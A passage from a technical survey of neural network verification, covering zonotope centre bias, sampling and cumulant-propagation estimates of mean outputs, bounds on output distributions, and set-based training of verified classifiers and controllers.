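Branch and bound can remove errors that remain under every choice of slopes. In the example, the upper bound on y is at least 3 for every slope, although y never exceeds 2. Splitting each neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case gives four cases, in which y is 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ - x₂ or 0. None of these exceeds 2 on the input box, so the upper bound becomes exact.

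The lower bound takes one more step. If both neurons are on, y = 2x₁, which can be as low as -2 on the whole box, although both neurons are on only when x₁ ≥ |x₂|. The β part of α,β-CROWN accounts for such conditions. It subtracts a non-negative multiple of each pre-activation that the case assumes to be non-negative, which can only lower the expression, and it tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. With both multipliers equal to 1, the expression becomes

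2x₁ - (x₁ + x₂) - (x₁ - x₂) = 0,

which proves that y is at least 0 in this case.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), from CORA's developers, keeps one slope per neuron and shrinks the input set instead. The input and output zonotopes share factors, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the inputs.

Suppose we want to prove that y is below 2.5. The chord-slope zonotope is 1 + x₁ + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, so y can reach 2.5 only if x₁ ≥ 0.5. We discard the other inputs and repeat the calculation with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Both pre-activations now have bounds [-0.5, 2], the chord slope rises to 0.8, and the zonotope becomes

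1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2β₁ + 0.2β₂.

Its largest value is 2.4, which completes the proof. Like α,β-CROWN, the full method also splits the problem into cases when it needs to.

### What tuning does to the centre

These searches all optimise a bound, and nothing in the objective keeps the centre near the mean. In the example, a search that minimises width could stop at any slope from 0 to 0.5, because they all give the zonotope a width of 4, although the centre bias ranges from 1.333 to 0.333. A search for the best lower bound ends at slope 0, where the bias is largest.

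With separate lines, tuning can narrow the range but move its midpoint further from the true mean. The area rule gives [-2, 3], whose midpoint of 0.5 is 0.167 below the true mean. Tuning gives [0, 3], which is two-fifths narrower, but its midpoint of 1.5 is 0.833 above the mean, five times as far away. The untuned midpoint was close only because the errors in the two bounds happened to offset each other.

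Tuning can also disturb biases that would otherwise cancel. If the network subtracts its second neuron from its first, the true mean is 0, and a zonotope with equal slopes has centre 0. Slopes of 0.5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second give the same upper bound, 2, but the range becomes [-3, 2], which moves the centre to -0.5. A search that optimises only the upper bound scores both choices of slopes equally.

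When a verifier shrinks the input set, the centre of the resulting zonotope is not an estimate of the average output over the original box. In the proof that y is below 2.5, the last zonotope has centre 1.6, but it covers only the inputs that might have been unsafe.

For first-layer neurons with independent uniform inputs, the chord slope already gives the smallest bias, so tuning a zonotope's slope can only increase it.

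Tuned bounds can still help later layers if the zonotope itself keeps the chord slope. In the worked network, tuning gives the range [0, 3] for y. This lowers the final output's centre from 0.5 to 0.333, just as storing the interval range did.

Adding the centre bias to the objective would not solve the problem, because computing the bias requires the true mean.

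## Methods that compute or bound the mean directly

A verifier gets an enclosure's centre without extra computation, but in the worked network the centre was 0.5, while the output's true mean was 7/48, or about 0.146. Methods that target the mean directly either only estimate it or give an interval that is certain to contain it.

### Sampling

The usual method is to draw N random inputs, run the network on each and average the outputs. If a single output has standard deviation s, the average has a typical error of s/√N.

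For the worked network, s is about 0.269, so an estimate of the mean from one random input has a smaller typical error than the zonotope's centre, which is off by 0.354. Averaging the output over ten thousand random inputs reduces the typical error to 0.0027, and each further decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many inputs.

Across 40 test cases on the battery network of Thompson and McCrory, the sampled means differed from the exact means by 0.0022 with a thousand samples and by 0.000068 with a million.

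Neither the number of inputs nor the depth of the network appears in s/√N, and the method works for any network that we can run. Its guarantee is only statistical, though. If every output lies in [a, b], Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean within

(b - a)√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the sample average, with probability at least 1 - δ. An enclosure can supply a and b. The worked network's output is never negative and its zonotope range ends at 2, so ten thousand samples give the mean to within 0.033 with 99% confidence.

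Sampling estimates the mean poorly when rare inputs dominate it. Suppose a network outputs a million on one input in a million and 0 on all others. Its mean is 1, but ten thousand samples give an average of 0 about 99% of the time. A sound enclosure contains the large output, however rare it is.

### Linearisation and moment propagation

The tangent method of Diamzon and Venturi requires the least computation. Applied to a whole network, it estimates the mean output as the output at the mean input. For the worked network, this is the output at (0, 0), which is 0. The estimate is 0.146 too low, but its error is less than half that of the zonotope's centre.

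The tangent also gives an estimate of the output variance. If each input is uniform within β of its mean, the estimate is β²/3 times the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. In the worked network, the last ReLU is off at the mean input, so all these slopes are zero and the estimated variance is zero.

Diamzon and Venturi nevertheless report excellent agreement with sampling on a deep network that approximates an integro-differential operator, even for large perturbations. They attribute this to errors cancelling across layers. Such cancellation needs weights of both signs. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in the worked network, the output is a convex function of the inputs, and the estimate is a lower bound on the mean by Jensen's inequality.

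Moment propagation carries a mean and a covariance matrix through the network instead of a single point. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trace the idea back at least to 1999, when Frey and Hinton published formulas for several activation functions. Each layer takes two steps:

1. An affine layer turns a mean m and covariance Σ into Wm + b and WΣWᵀ. This is exact.
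2. For the ReLU, we pretend that the pre-activations are Gaussian with this mean and covariance, and compute the mean and covariance of the outputs.

In the worked network, both hidden pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 2/3, and they are uncorrelated. The Gaussian formula gives each neuron a mean of 0.326 after the ReLU, compared with the true value of 0.333. This makes the mean of y - 1 about -0.349 and its variance 0.454. Applying the formula again gives an output mean of 0.130, which is 0.016 too low.

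Part of this accuracy is luck. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so the method assumes that the two hidden neurons have zero covariance. Their true covariance is -1/36, which lowers the variance of y to 0.389. Using the exact mean and variance of y in the Gaussian formula gives a worse estimate, 0.117.

For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the Gaussian formula gives the exact mean, and Thompson and McCrory's formulas from January 2026 also give the exact variance. Their formula for the covariance of two ReLU outputs uses only the density and distribution functions of one- and two-dimensional Gaussians, whereas an earlier exact formula was an infinite series.

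### Cumulant propagation

Cumulants describe the shape of a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. A Gaussian's higher-order cumulants are all zero, so a distribution's higher-order cumulants measure how far it is from Gaussian.

In the worked network, correcting for higher cumulants of y brings the estimate closer to the true value of 0.146. The estimate is 0.117 with the exact mean and variance of y, 0.127 after a correction for the third cumulant, and 0.133 after a further correction for the fourth.

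Wu and colleagues, who work at the Alignment Research Center, developed this into an algorithm for wide networks in May 2026. The organisation wants to predict rare failures of AI systems from their weights, since sampling would usually miss them. The user chooses a highest order K, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. For a standard Gaussian input, the covariance matrix is the identity and all other cumulants are zero.
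2. At each matrix multiplication, transform the cumulants of order k with k copies of the weight matrix. This is exact apart from errors already present.
3. At each activation function, expand the function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution. Use a truncated series to compute the new cumulants up to order K.
4. At the output, return the first-order cumulants.

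For K = 2, this is a form of moment propagation. The new covariance of two different neurons is approximately their old covariance times p_i p_j, where p_i is the probability that neuron i is on. This is the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. In a random network of large width n, the covariance of two neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms are small.

A neuron's variance does not shrink with the width, so the same truncation would leave an error that remains at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the Gaussian variances exactly. For higher cumulants in which a neuron occurs more than once, they use a similar method, expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one number from the next order, which for K = 1 is the sum of all variances. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

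Higher orders are more accurate but much more expensive. For a ReLU network of width n with L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues give these leading terms for the number of arithmetic operations:

| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order 1/n | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | order 1/n² | 7n³L | same |
| 3 | order 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
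| 4 | order 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

Running the network on one input takes about 2n²L operations. The first-order method therefore takes about as much computation as running the network on two samples, and the second-order method at width 256 takes as much as running it on roughly 900. The factorised version stores the highest cumulants in a compact form and returns the same answer.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about running time for networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs at n² operations each, so it takes time of order n²/ε². The first theorem is that the basic algorithm achieves the same error within the same time. The second is that the factorised algorithm needs only time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order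 1/n². Both theorems require that ε not shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

The theorems do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues tested it experimentally. They drew random ReLU networks with widths up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and computed reference values from about 17 billion samples. With width 256 and 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its points more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

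The factorised algorithms' advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. With 2 hidden layers they were about 1,000 times better, but with 8 they were worse than sampling at K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms' mean squared error grows as (L/n)^K, which roughly agrees with their measurements. The error of sampling does not grow this way. Their comparison counts operations rather than running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

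The algorithm does especially well on rare events. One test replaced the last activation function with a check for whether its input exceeds 3, so the mean became a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the third-order algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695, where sampling is less accurate than guessing zero.

The tests leave open how well the algorithm works on trained networks, which are the ones engineers compute enclosures for. Training makes weights depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center expects that particular higher-order cumulants then matter much more, and that the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. The one experiment with training trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Training on the second-order estimate worked, but slightly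 less efficiently than training on samples.

Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so no zonotope encloses the outputs and there is no centre to compare with the mean from moment propagation. We can compare the two in the first layer if the inputs are uniform on [-1, 1] instead. At width 256, a typical neuron with these random weights then has a mean output of about 0.33. Moment propagation gives almost exactly this value, while the centre of the zonotope is about 4.5.

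Real data seldom follow a simple formula. Wu and colleagues mention that Fischer and others used covariance propagation in 2022 to train small digit classifiers, starting from measured statistics of each class of images. This shows that the approach can work on real data, but it does not bound the error. The algorithms also do poorly on narrow networks, such as many controllers, where a higher order can make the estimate worse.

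The Alignment Research Center is trying to improve the method for deeper networks through a contest on AIcrowd. Its example task is to estimate the mean activations of random networks with width 256 and 8 hidden layers, using about 34 billion operations per network, which is enough for roughly 32,000 samples. The rules also allow sampling. The organisers planned to announce results on 1 October 2026.

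### A sound interval for the mean

The theorems above average over random weights, so they give no bound for one particular network. A zonotope does, if we keep the factors that describe the inputs apart from the error factors that the ReLU steps add. Let c be the centre and g₁, g₂, … the coefficients of the error factors. When the input factors have mean zero, the centre bias comes only from the averages of the error factors, as in the worked network. Each average must lie between -1 and 1, so the true mean lies within

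c ± (|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

This holds for any input distribution with the right mean, whether or not the factors are independent.

In the worked network, y = 1 + x₁ + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂. The error coefficients add up to 1, so the mean of y lies in [0, 2]. The true mean is 2/3, and the zonotope's range is [-1, 3]. For the final output, the centre is 0.5 and the error coefficients again add up to 1, so its mean lies in [-0.5, 1.5]. Since the output is never negative, we can shorten this interval to [0, 1.5].

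The input factors need not have mean exactly zero. If we know only that the mean of x₁ lies between -0.2 and 0.2, the interval for the mean of y becomes [-0.2, 2.2].

**The effect of the slope.** For a single neuron, the mean interval is as wide as the band is tall, so it is narrowest at the chord slope. If both hidden neurons in the worked network have slope λ, the results for y are:

| Slope λ | Range of y | Interval for the mean of y |
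|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| 0.25 | [-0.5, 3.5] | [0, 3] |
| 0.5 (chord) | [-1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| 1 | [-2, 6] | [0, 4] |

Raising the slope from 0 to 0.5 halves the width of the mean interval but leaves the width of the range unchanged. A steeper line moves part of the variation from the error factors to x₁, which still widens the range but averages to zero. The lower end of the mean interval stays at 0 because the bottom edge of each band is λ times the pre-activation, whose mean is zero.

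In the second layer the chord slope loses this advantage. If the first layer keeps the chord slope and the last ReLU has slope λ up to 0.5, the mean interval for the output is [-λ, 2 - λ]. Its width is 2 for every such λ, because a steeper line passes on more of the first layer's error and adds that much less of its own. A verifier can compute the interval for several slopes and intersect the results, as it does for ranges.

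**Splitting the inputs.** Smaller input boxes give smaller errors. Suppose we cut the worked network's box at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 into four equal squares and compute a zonotope for each. The inputs are still uniform in each square, so the input factors still have mean zero. The mean of y lies in [1, 1.5] in the two squares where x₁ is positive, and in [0, 0.5] in the other two. Averaging the lower and upper bounds over the four squares puts the mean for the whole box in [0.5, 1], an interval a quarter as wide as the original.

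The final output's interval is [0, 0.9] in the first two squares, and the output is exactly 0 in the others. The average is [0, 0.45], compared with [0, 1.5] before. But halving every input range creates 2^d boxes for d inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

Verifiers such as CROWN bound the output between two linear functions of the inputs. The average of a linear function is its value at the mean input, so the values of these two functions there bound the mean output. For y, the lower bound found earlier was 2αx₁ and the upper bound was x₁ + 2. At the mean input, x₁ = 0, they give [0, 2] for every α, so tuning α changes the bounds on the output range but not the interval for the mean.

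For the final output, we can use the tuned range of y, [0, 3]. The chord of the last ReLU then gives the upper line (2/3)y, which is at most (2/3)(x₁ + 2). With a lower line of slope 0, the mean lies in [0, 4/3], slightly tighter than the zonotope's [0, 1.5].

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) tightens the linear functions by estimating each neuron's range from random samples. In the paper's tests, this increased the certified input radius by a factor of up to 3.31 over an earlier probabilistic method. The method is designed to bound the output range, and its bounds hold with a stated confidence of at least 99% instead of with certainty. Rare failures would affect a bound on the mean less than a bound on the range. If a linear bound fails on a fraction p of the inputs, by at most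 D, the resulting bound on the mean is wrong by at most pD.

### Bounds on the whole output distribution

Some methods bound the distribution function F, where F(t) is the probability that the output Y is at most t. If Y always lies between a and b, its mean follows from

E[Y] = b - ∫ F(t) dt, with the integral from a to b.

The part of [a, b] above Y has length b - Y. A point t lies in that part with probability F(t), so the mean of b - Y is the integral of F over [a, b].

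In the worked network, the output lies in [0, 1] and its distribution function is

F(t) = 1 - (1 - t)(5 - t)/16.

At t = 0 this is 11/16, the probability that the last ReLU is off. The integral from 0 to 1 is 41/48, so the mean is 7/48, as before.

If we know only a lower and an upper bound on F, the upper bound gives the smallest possible mean and the lower bound gives the largest. These two means differ by the area between the bounds, so an average gap of 0.01 over [a, b] confines the mean to an interval 1% as long as [a, b].

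Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, bound the distribution of a network's output. For a ReLU network, they list the regions of the input box on which the network is affine. In each region they take the part where the output is at most t, cut it into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), and integrate the input density over them. The integrals sum to the probability that the output is at most t, and this value is exact if the density is a piecewise polynomial.

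For other densities, the method uses piecewise polynomials above and below the true density. For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, it constructs one ReLU network whose output is never below the original network's and another whose output is never above it. Using more pieces brings both bounds closer to the true distribution function.

Their network with the most neurons had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, was trained on diabetes data, and was tested with Gaussian noise on one input. Over 73 test cases, the average gap between the bounds was 0.013, so the mean interval would be about 1.3% as wide as the output interval. For networks that classify irises and wines, with one to three random inputs, the average gap ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076.

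Kofnov and colleagues also compared their bounds with 100 million random samples. In the diabetes experiment, the sampled distribution function lay outside the bounds at 7 of 20 points on average. The sampling errors need not be large for this to happen, because where the distribution function is nearly flat, the bounds are so close together that even a tiny error can put the sampled value outside them.

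The method is limited to a few random inputs because the number of affine regions can grow rapidly as inputs are added. For three layers of 12 neurons, the general bound on that number is on the order of 1,700 with one random input and 5 billion with three. Kofnov and colleagues list larger networks as a goal for future work.

### Inputs with an uncertain distribution

Engineers may not know the input distribution exactly. For example, they may know only that a sensor's error is Gaussian with a mean between 0 and 1. In *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, Goubault and Putot (2024) describe such an input by a p-box, a pair of curves that enclose every distribution function the input might have. They approximate the p-box by a Dempster-Shafer structure, which is a list of intervals, each with a probability. Within each interval, the probability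 may be spread in any way.

Their most precise method, described earlier, propagates a separate zonotope from each small box of inputs. It currently requires independent inputs. It produces a list of zonotopes with probabilities, and the probability-weighted averages of the lower and upper ends of their ranges bound the mean.

For the four squares in the worked network, this gives [-0.25, 1.75] for the mean of y. The earlier interval, [0.5, 1], was narrower because it also used the fact that the inputs have mean zero in each square's coordinates. If we don't know how the inputs are distributed inside the squares, we have to use the wider interval.

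Goubault and Putot tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks have five inputs and six hidden layers. For one property, they cut the input ranges into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 pieces, giving 600,000 zonotopes. On one network, the method took 48 seconds to compute bounds of 0.004 and 0.081 on the probability that the first of five scores is the largest. ProbStars, a method by Tran and others that assumes Gaussian inputs, took 2,102 seconds to compute a value of 0.035.

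They also tested controllers for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Each analysis took between 69 and 84 seconds, compared with 1,496 to 13,133 seconds for ProbStars without approximation. Some of the upper bounds were loose. One was 0.034 for an event whose probability was about 0.00000008 according to ProbStars. An error of that size may be acceptable when estimating a mean, but it makes the bound of little use for assessing a rare failure.

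Probabilistic abstract interpretation gives up soundness to better describe typical behavior. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) applies it to small networks. The method groups values into classes and records the probability of each class. At each layer, it spreads each class's probability evenly over the values in that class, applies the layer, and groups the results again.

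One of their examples has two inputs between -3 and 3 and two neurons that each compute the ReLU of the inputs' sum. With only the classes negative, zero and positive, the method gives a probability of 1/2 that both neurons are off and 1/2 that both are on. This is correct for uniform inputs, but computing the mean requires finer classes because the signs alone do not determine it.

Spreading probability evenly within a class resembles the step in Wendl and colleagues' proposition that replaces the true pre-activation with a uniform one on its whole range. With many small classes, the method assumes uniformity only within each class, so it distorts the distribution less. To capture how neurons depend on one another, the method must record their joint distribution, and the number of classes then grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

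## Classifiers and controllers trained on the centre of the enclosure

Set-based training uses the centre of an enclosure, which verifiers usually ignore. At every training step, the method encloses the network's outputs for a small set of inputs, then changes the weights to make the centre more accurate and the enclosure smaller. Koller and colleagues published the method for image classifiers in 2025, and Wendl and colleagues extended it to controllers in 2026. Centre bias could matter in practice here, because if the centre is far from the network's average output, the accuracy part of the training corrects the error of the centre instead of the error of the average.

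### The loss and the gradient set

Suppose an input has the correct answer t, and the network's output zonotope has centre c and generator matrix G. Koller and colleagues minimise

(1 - τ) L(t, c) + (τ/ε) F.

L is an ordinary training loss (cross-entropy for classifiers). F is the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, divided by the number of outputs n. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a small enclosure matters relative to an accurate centre.

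If the factors are independent and uniform, F for a single output is √3 times the zonotope's standard deviation. The two parts of the loss then act on the mean and the spread of this assumed distribution. Verification requires a narrow interval hull, which a small F does not guarantee. With a hundred equal generators, for example, the hull's radius is ten times F.

The gradient of this loss is itself a zonotope, which Koller and colleagues call a gradient set. It has

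centre (1 - τ)∇L(t, c) and generators τG/(εnF).

Each output c + Gβ gets its own gradient, found by using the same β in the gradient set. The generator part points from the centre towards that output, so a step against it pulls the output back towards the centre. (Differentiating F as defined gives n² where the paper has n. For ten classes, the printed gradient therefore penalises size ten times as strongly as the printed loss.)

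### One training step

A training step with learning rate η works as follows:

1. Build the input zonotope. In the simplest version it has centre x and generators εI.
2. Pass it through the network, using the chord slope at each unstable ReLU.
3. Compute the gradient set at the output.
4. Pass the gradient set backwards. An affine layer multiplies its centre and generators by the transpose of W. At an unstable ReLU, the slope and the error interval depend on l and u, so the calculation includes their derivatives too.
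5. Update each affine layer. If the gradient set there has centre c′ and generators G′, and the zonotope that entered the layer had centre c₀ and generators G₀, then W changes by -η(c′c₀ᵀ + G′G₀ᵀ) and b by -ηc′.

An example of this effect is the neuron max(0, 2x + 1) with x between -1 and 1, whose zonotope is 1.125 + 1.5β₁ + 0.375β₂. The target is 1, L is half the squared error, and τ is 0.1. The output at x = 0 is already 1, so ordinary training on that input would change nothing, but the centre is 0.125 too high. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers the weight from 2 to 1.923 and the bias from 1 to 0.873. This reduces the centre to 1.016 and the enclosure's width from 3.75 to 3.56, but it also lowers the output at x = 0 to 0.873.

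For a uniform x this is a sensible correction, because the centre is the mean output, which was too high. Now let x be the average of a hundred independent pixels, each uniform on [-1, 1]. The bounds and the centre stay the same, but the mean output is now almost exactly 1. The accuracy loss still lowers b by 0.084, even though the mean output no longer has the error this corrects.

The example also shows that the accuracy loss affects the enclosure's size. The centre of an unstable neuron rises with the width of its bounds, so shrinking the weights can lower it. With τ = 0, the step would still reduce the weight by 0.023. If the centre were too low, the same loss would increase the weight and widen the enclosure.

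### Results on images

Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on four image datasets and compared set-based training with three other methods. TRADES trains on adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors. IBP uses intervals to bound the worst case during training, and SABR uses smaller intervals placed near an attack.

For each method, they measured accuracy on unchanged images, accuracy under a strong attack, and the share of images for which a single zonotope pass proves the answer correct on the whole box. (They define the second measure as the share of images on which the attack succeeds, but the numbers only make sense as the share on which it fails.) Each cell below gives the three percentages in that order, averaged over the best three of five runs.

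| Dataset and radius | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4 / 98.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0 / 67.4 / 0 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 91.3 / 78.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1 / 19.8 / 0 | 9.6 / 8.8 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 14.8 / 0.02 |

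Set-based training classified both unchanged and attacked images more accurately than both interval methods on all four datasets. Its verified accuracy was the highest only on MNIST (handwritten digits), by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between its own runs. It was 2.2 points behind SABR on CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and 7.3 points behind IBP on SVHN (house numbers). On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, its verified accuracy was almost zero, although it classified nearly 15% of the images correctly under attack.

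The baselines may have been at a disadvantage. Koller and colleagues kept as close as they could to the settings in the original papers but used smaller networks, for which other settings might work better. Mao, Balauca and Vechev warn in *CTBench* that papers on certified training often compare methods with under-tuned settings and different verifiers. A verifier that splits the problem into cases would also verify more images, perhaps by different amounts for each method. Koller and colleagues avoided such verifiers because they can take many hours, while the single zonotope pass checks all 10,000 MNIST test images in about 30 minutes.

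Training on MNIST took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 6 for ordinary training, 20 for IBP and 52 for SABR. To save memory, Koller and colleagues carried the ReLU errors through the network as intervals and added them at the end. They also replaced the box with a smaller zonotope built from several attacks and centred on the average attacked image, so even in the ideal case the centre of the output enclosure no longer estimates the average output over the box around the original image.

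The effect of each part of the loss is easier to see on a smaller, three-layer network. With the weight τ of the size penalty set to 0, a zonotope pass still verified 89.4% of MNIST images. This share rose to 94.0% at τ = 0.1, the best setting, and fell to 88.9% at τ = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 32.0% to 41.6% but reduced accuracy on unchanged images from 61.4% to 54.9%.

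So most of the verifiability comes from training on the centre, without an explicit penalty on size. One likely reason is that the centre depends on the width of the bounds, as in the single neuron. Another is the shifted input set. The MNIST result for τ = 0.1 is identical to the one Koller and colleagues report for attack-based sets, which suggests that they used those sets throughout this test. Training on attacked images is probably not enough by itself, since TRADES also does this and its networks had a verified accuracy of zero, though they used the larger architecture.

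### Which enclosure to use during training

Koller and colleagues also repeated set-based training on MNIST with three different enclosures. These are the verified accuracies, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Enclosure used in training | Three-layer network | Six-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, Koller and colleagues' rule | 96.13 ± 0.13 | 97.08 ± 0.08 |
| Zonotope, Singh and colleagues' rule | 94.44 ± 2.57 | 96.88 ± 0.19 |
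| Intervals | 95.35 ± 0.27 | 95.96 ± 0.21 |

The first two rows appear to use the same enclosure, because the appendix lists ReLU as the activation function of both networks, and both groups use the chord slope for ReLU. If so, the comparison does not test slopes, and the gap of 1.69 points is due to chance or to differences in the implementation. The large spread in the second row fits this explanation, as do the best single runs, which reached 96.25% and 96.04%. Koller and colleagues attribute the first row's lead to its smaller approximation errors, but their proof that the errors are smaller covers only s-shaped functions such as tanh.

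The result can also be read another way, because Koller and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' minimum-range rule for the comparison, and that rule would give an unstable ReLU a slope of 0. They do not say which rule their code used. If it used slope 0, the second row had taller bands for most neurons and a higher centre for all unstable ones, and the result cannot separate the two effects. The interval row has the same problem, and intervals also discard the shared factors.

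Results for the same network differ as much between tables as between enclosures. The three-layer network reached 94.0% in the test of τ and 96.1% here. The six-layer network reached 95.9% in the main comparison and 97.1% here. Unstated settings must have changed between these experiments, so a lead of a point or less is weak evidence that one enclosure is better than another.

### The centre as an expected value in control

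Wendl and colleagues train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. An actor network maps the measured state of a system to an action, and a critic network estimates the total future reward of that action. The standard algorithm trains the critic towards a target y, which it computes from the observed reward and the critic's estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

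In the set-based version, a box of radius ε around the state represents every possible measurement error. The actor turns it into a zonotope of actions, and the critic turns the states and actions together into an interval of value estimates with centre c and width D. The critic's loss is

½(c - y)² + (η/ε) ln D

where η is now a weight for the size penalty. Wendl and colleagues derive this loss from Bayes' rule, by which the posterior probability is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

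1. **Prior.** Assume that the critic's output q is uniform on its interval. Its density is 1/D, and the negative logarithm of this is ln D.
2. **Likelihood.** Assume that the target y is Gaussian with mean q and variance η/ε. The negative logarithm is (ε/η) × ½(q - y)², plus a constant.
3. **Expected value.** The enclosure gives a whole set of values for q, so replace q by the zonotope's expected value, c.
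4. **Sum.** Add the two negative logarithms and multiply by η/ε.

At the third step, Wendl and colleagues use their Proposition 5 to interpret c as the network's expected output. The proposition covers one layer with uniform pre-activations. The critic networks have two hidden layers and at least three inputs, so c only approximates the expected output.

The same step also drops the variance of q. The average of (q - y)² is (c - y)² plus this variance, which is D²/12 for a uniform q, so averaging the whole loss would add a second size penalty, D²/24. With the logarithm alone, halving D lowers the loss by the same amount however small D already is, so the incentive to flatten the critic never fades. In the experiments, raising the critic's weight η from 0.01 to 1 made training converge poorly and reduced performance at small perturbations.

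For the actor, Wendl and colleagues assume that the probability of an action being optimal grows exponentially with the critic's estimate. Taking logarithms gives an objective to maximise. In the cheaper variant, called SA-PC, only the actor works with sets, and the objective is

Q(s, a) - (η/ε) × (sum of the logarithms of the action widths)

where s is the measured state, a is the centre of the action set and Q is the critic. Even if a is the true mean action, Q(s, a) is the average of Q over the actions only if Q is linear there. The full variant, SA-SC, also encloses the critic's outputs and can penalise their width.

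During training, the agent executes the centre of the action set with some exploration noise, whereas the finished controller executes the actor's output for the measured state. If the centre is biased, the agent trains on actions that differ slightly from those it will later take.

### Verified controllers

The main tests cover four simulated tasks: a drone that moves only up and down, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, an inverted pendulum, and a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The actors have hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and were trained with ε = 0.1. Wendl and colleagues compared them with actors trained by the standard method, by three methods that train on attacks, and by RORL, which smooths the networks' responses to perturbed states. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

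The measure of success is a lower bound on the total reward, computed by enclosing every state the system can reach. At each time step, the calculation adds half the enclosure's width to the distance between its centre and the goal. The printed formula can underestimate this width because it adds the state variables before measuring the width. If a vehicle's x and y coordinates always deviate from the goal by equal and opposite amounts of up to 1, the worst total distance is 2, but the formula gives 0. Measuring each variable's width separately and then adding the widths avoids this error. The error could matter for the vehicle and the second drone, whose rewards weight two coordinates equally.

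By this measure, the set-based agents remained verifiable at perturbations up to 9 times as large as the other methods could handle. Agents trained on a particular attack did better than standard agents under that attack, but their guaranteed reward was no better. Set-based agents were also much easier to verify. These are the times for the obstacle task:

| Verification tool | Standard agent | Set-based agent |
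|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | failed | 4 s |
| NNV | failed | 1,903 s |

CORA, which Wendl and colleagues also used for training, became over 200 times faster, and CROWN-Reach became about 6 times faster. The other tools do not rely on zonotopes, so the advantage does not come only from fitting the agent to one verifier.

On the three tasks with reported times, SA-PC took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as standard training, and SA-SC took 4 to 5 times as long. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, SA-PC took nearly 8 times as long. No existing tool can verify Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues tested it with random noise and attacks. SA-PC did better than the baseline in these tests, but they don't provide a guarantee. Wendl and colleagues also report that SA-PC agents can be overcautious; the first drone, for example, reaches its goal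 more slowly. Every agent still needs verification after training, and the proof applies to the real system only if the model of its dynamics is accurate.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to another kind of safety proof. It uses zonotopes to simultaneously train and verify a network that serves as a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

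### Does the centre need to be the mean?

None of these experiments measured the centre bias, but there is reason to expect it to shrink during training. The true mean lies inside any sound enclosure, so the bias of an output is at most half the width of its hull. On the first thousand MNIST test images, the widths of the ten outputs added up to 1.85 on average for the set-based network and 276 for the TRADES network. The absolute values of the ten biases therefore add up to at most 0.93 on average for the set-based network and 138 for the TRADES network. These limits assume that the mean is taken over the same inputs that the enclosure covers.

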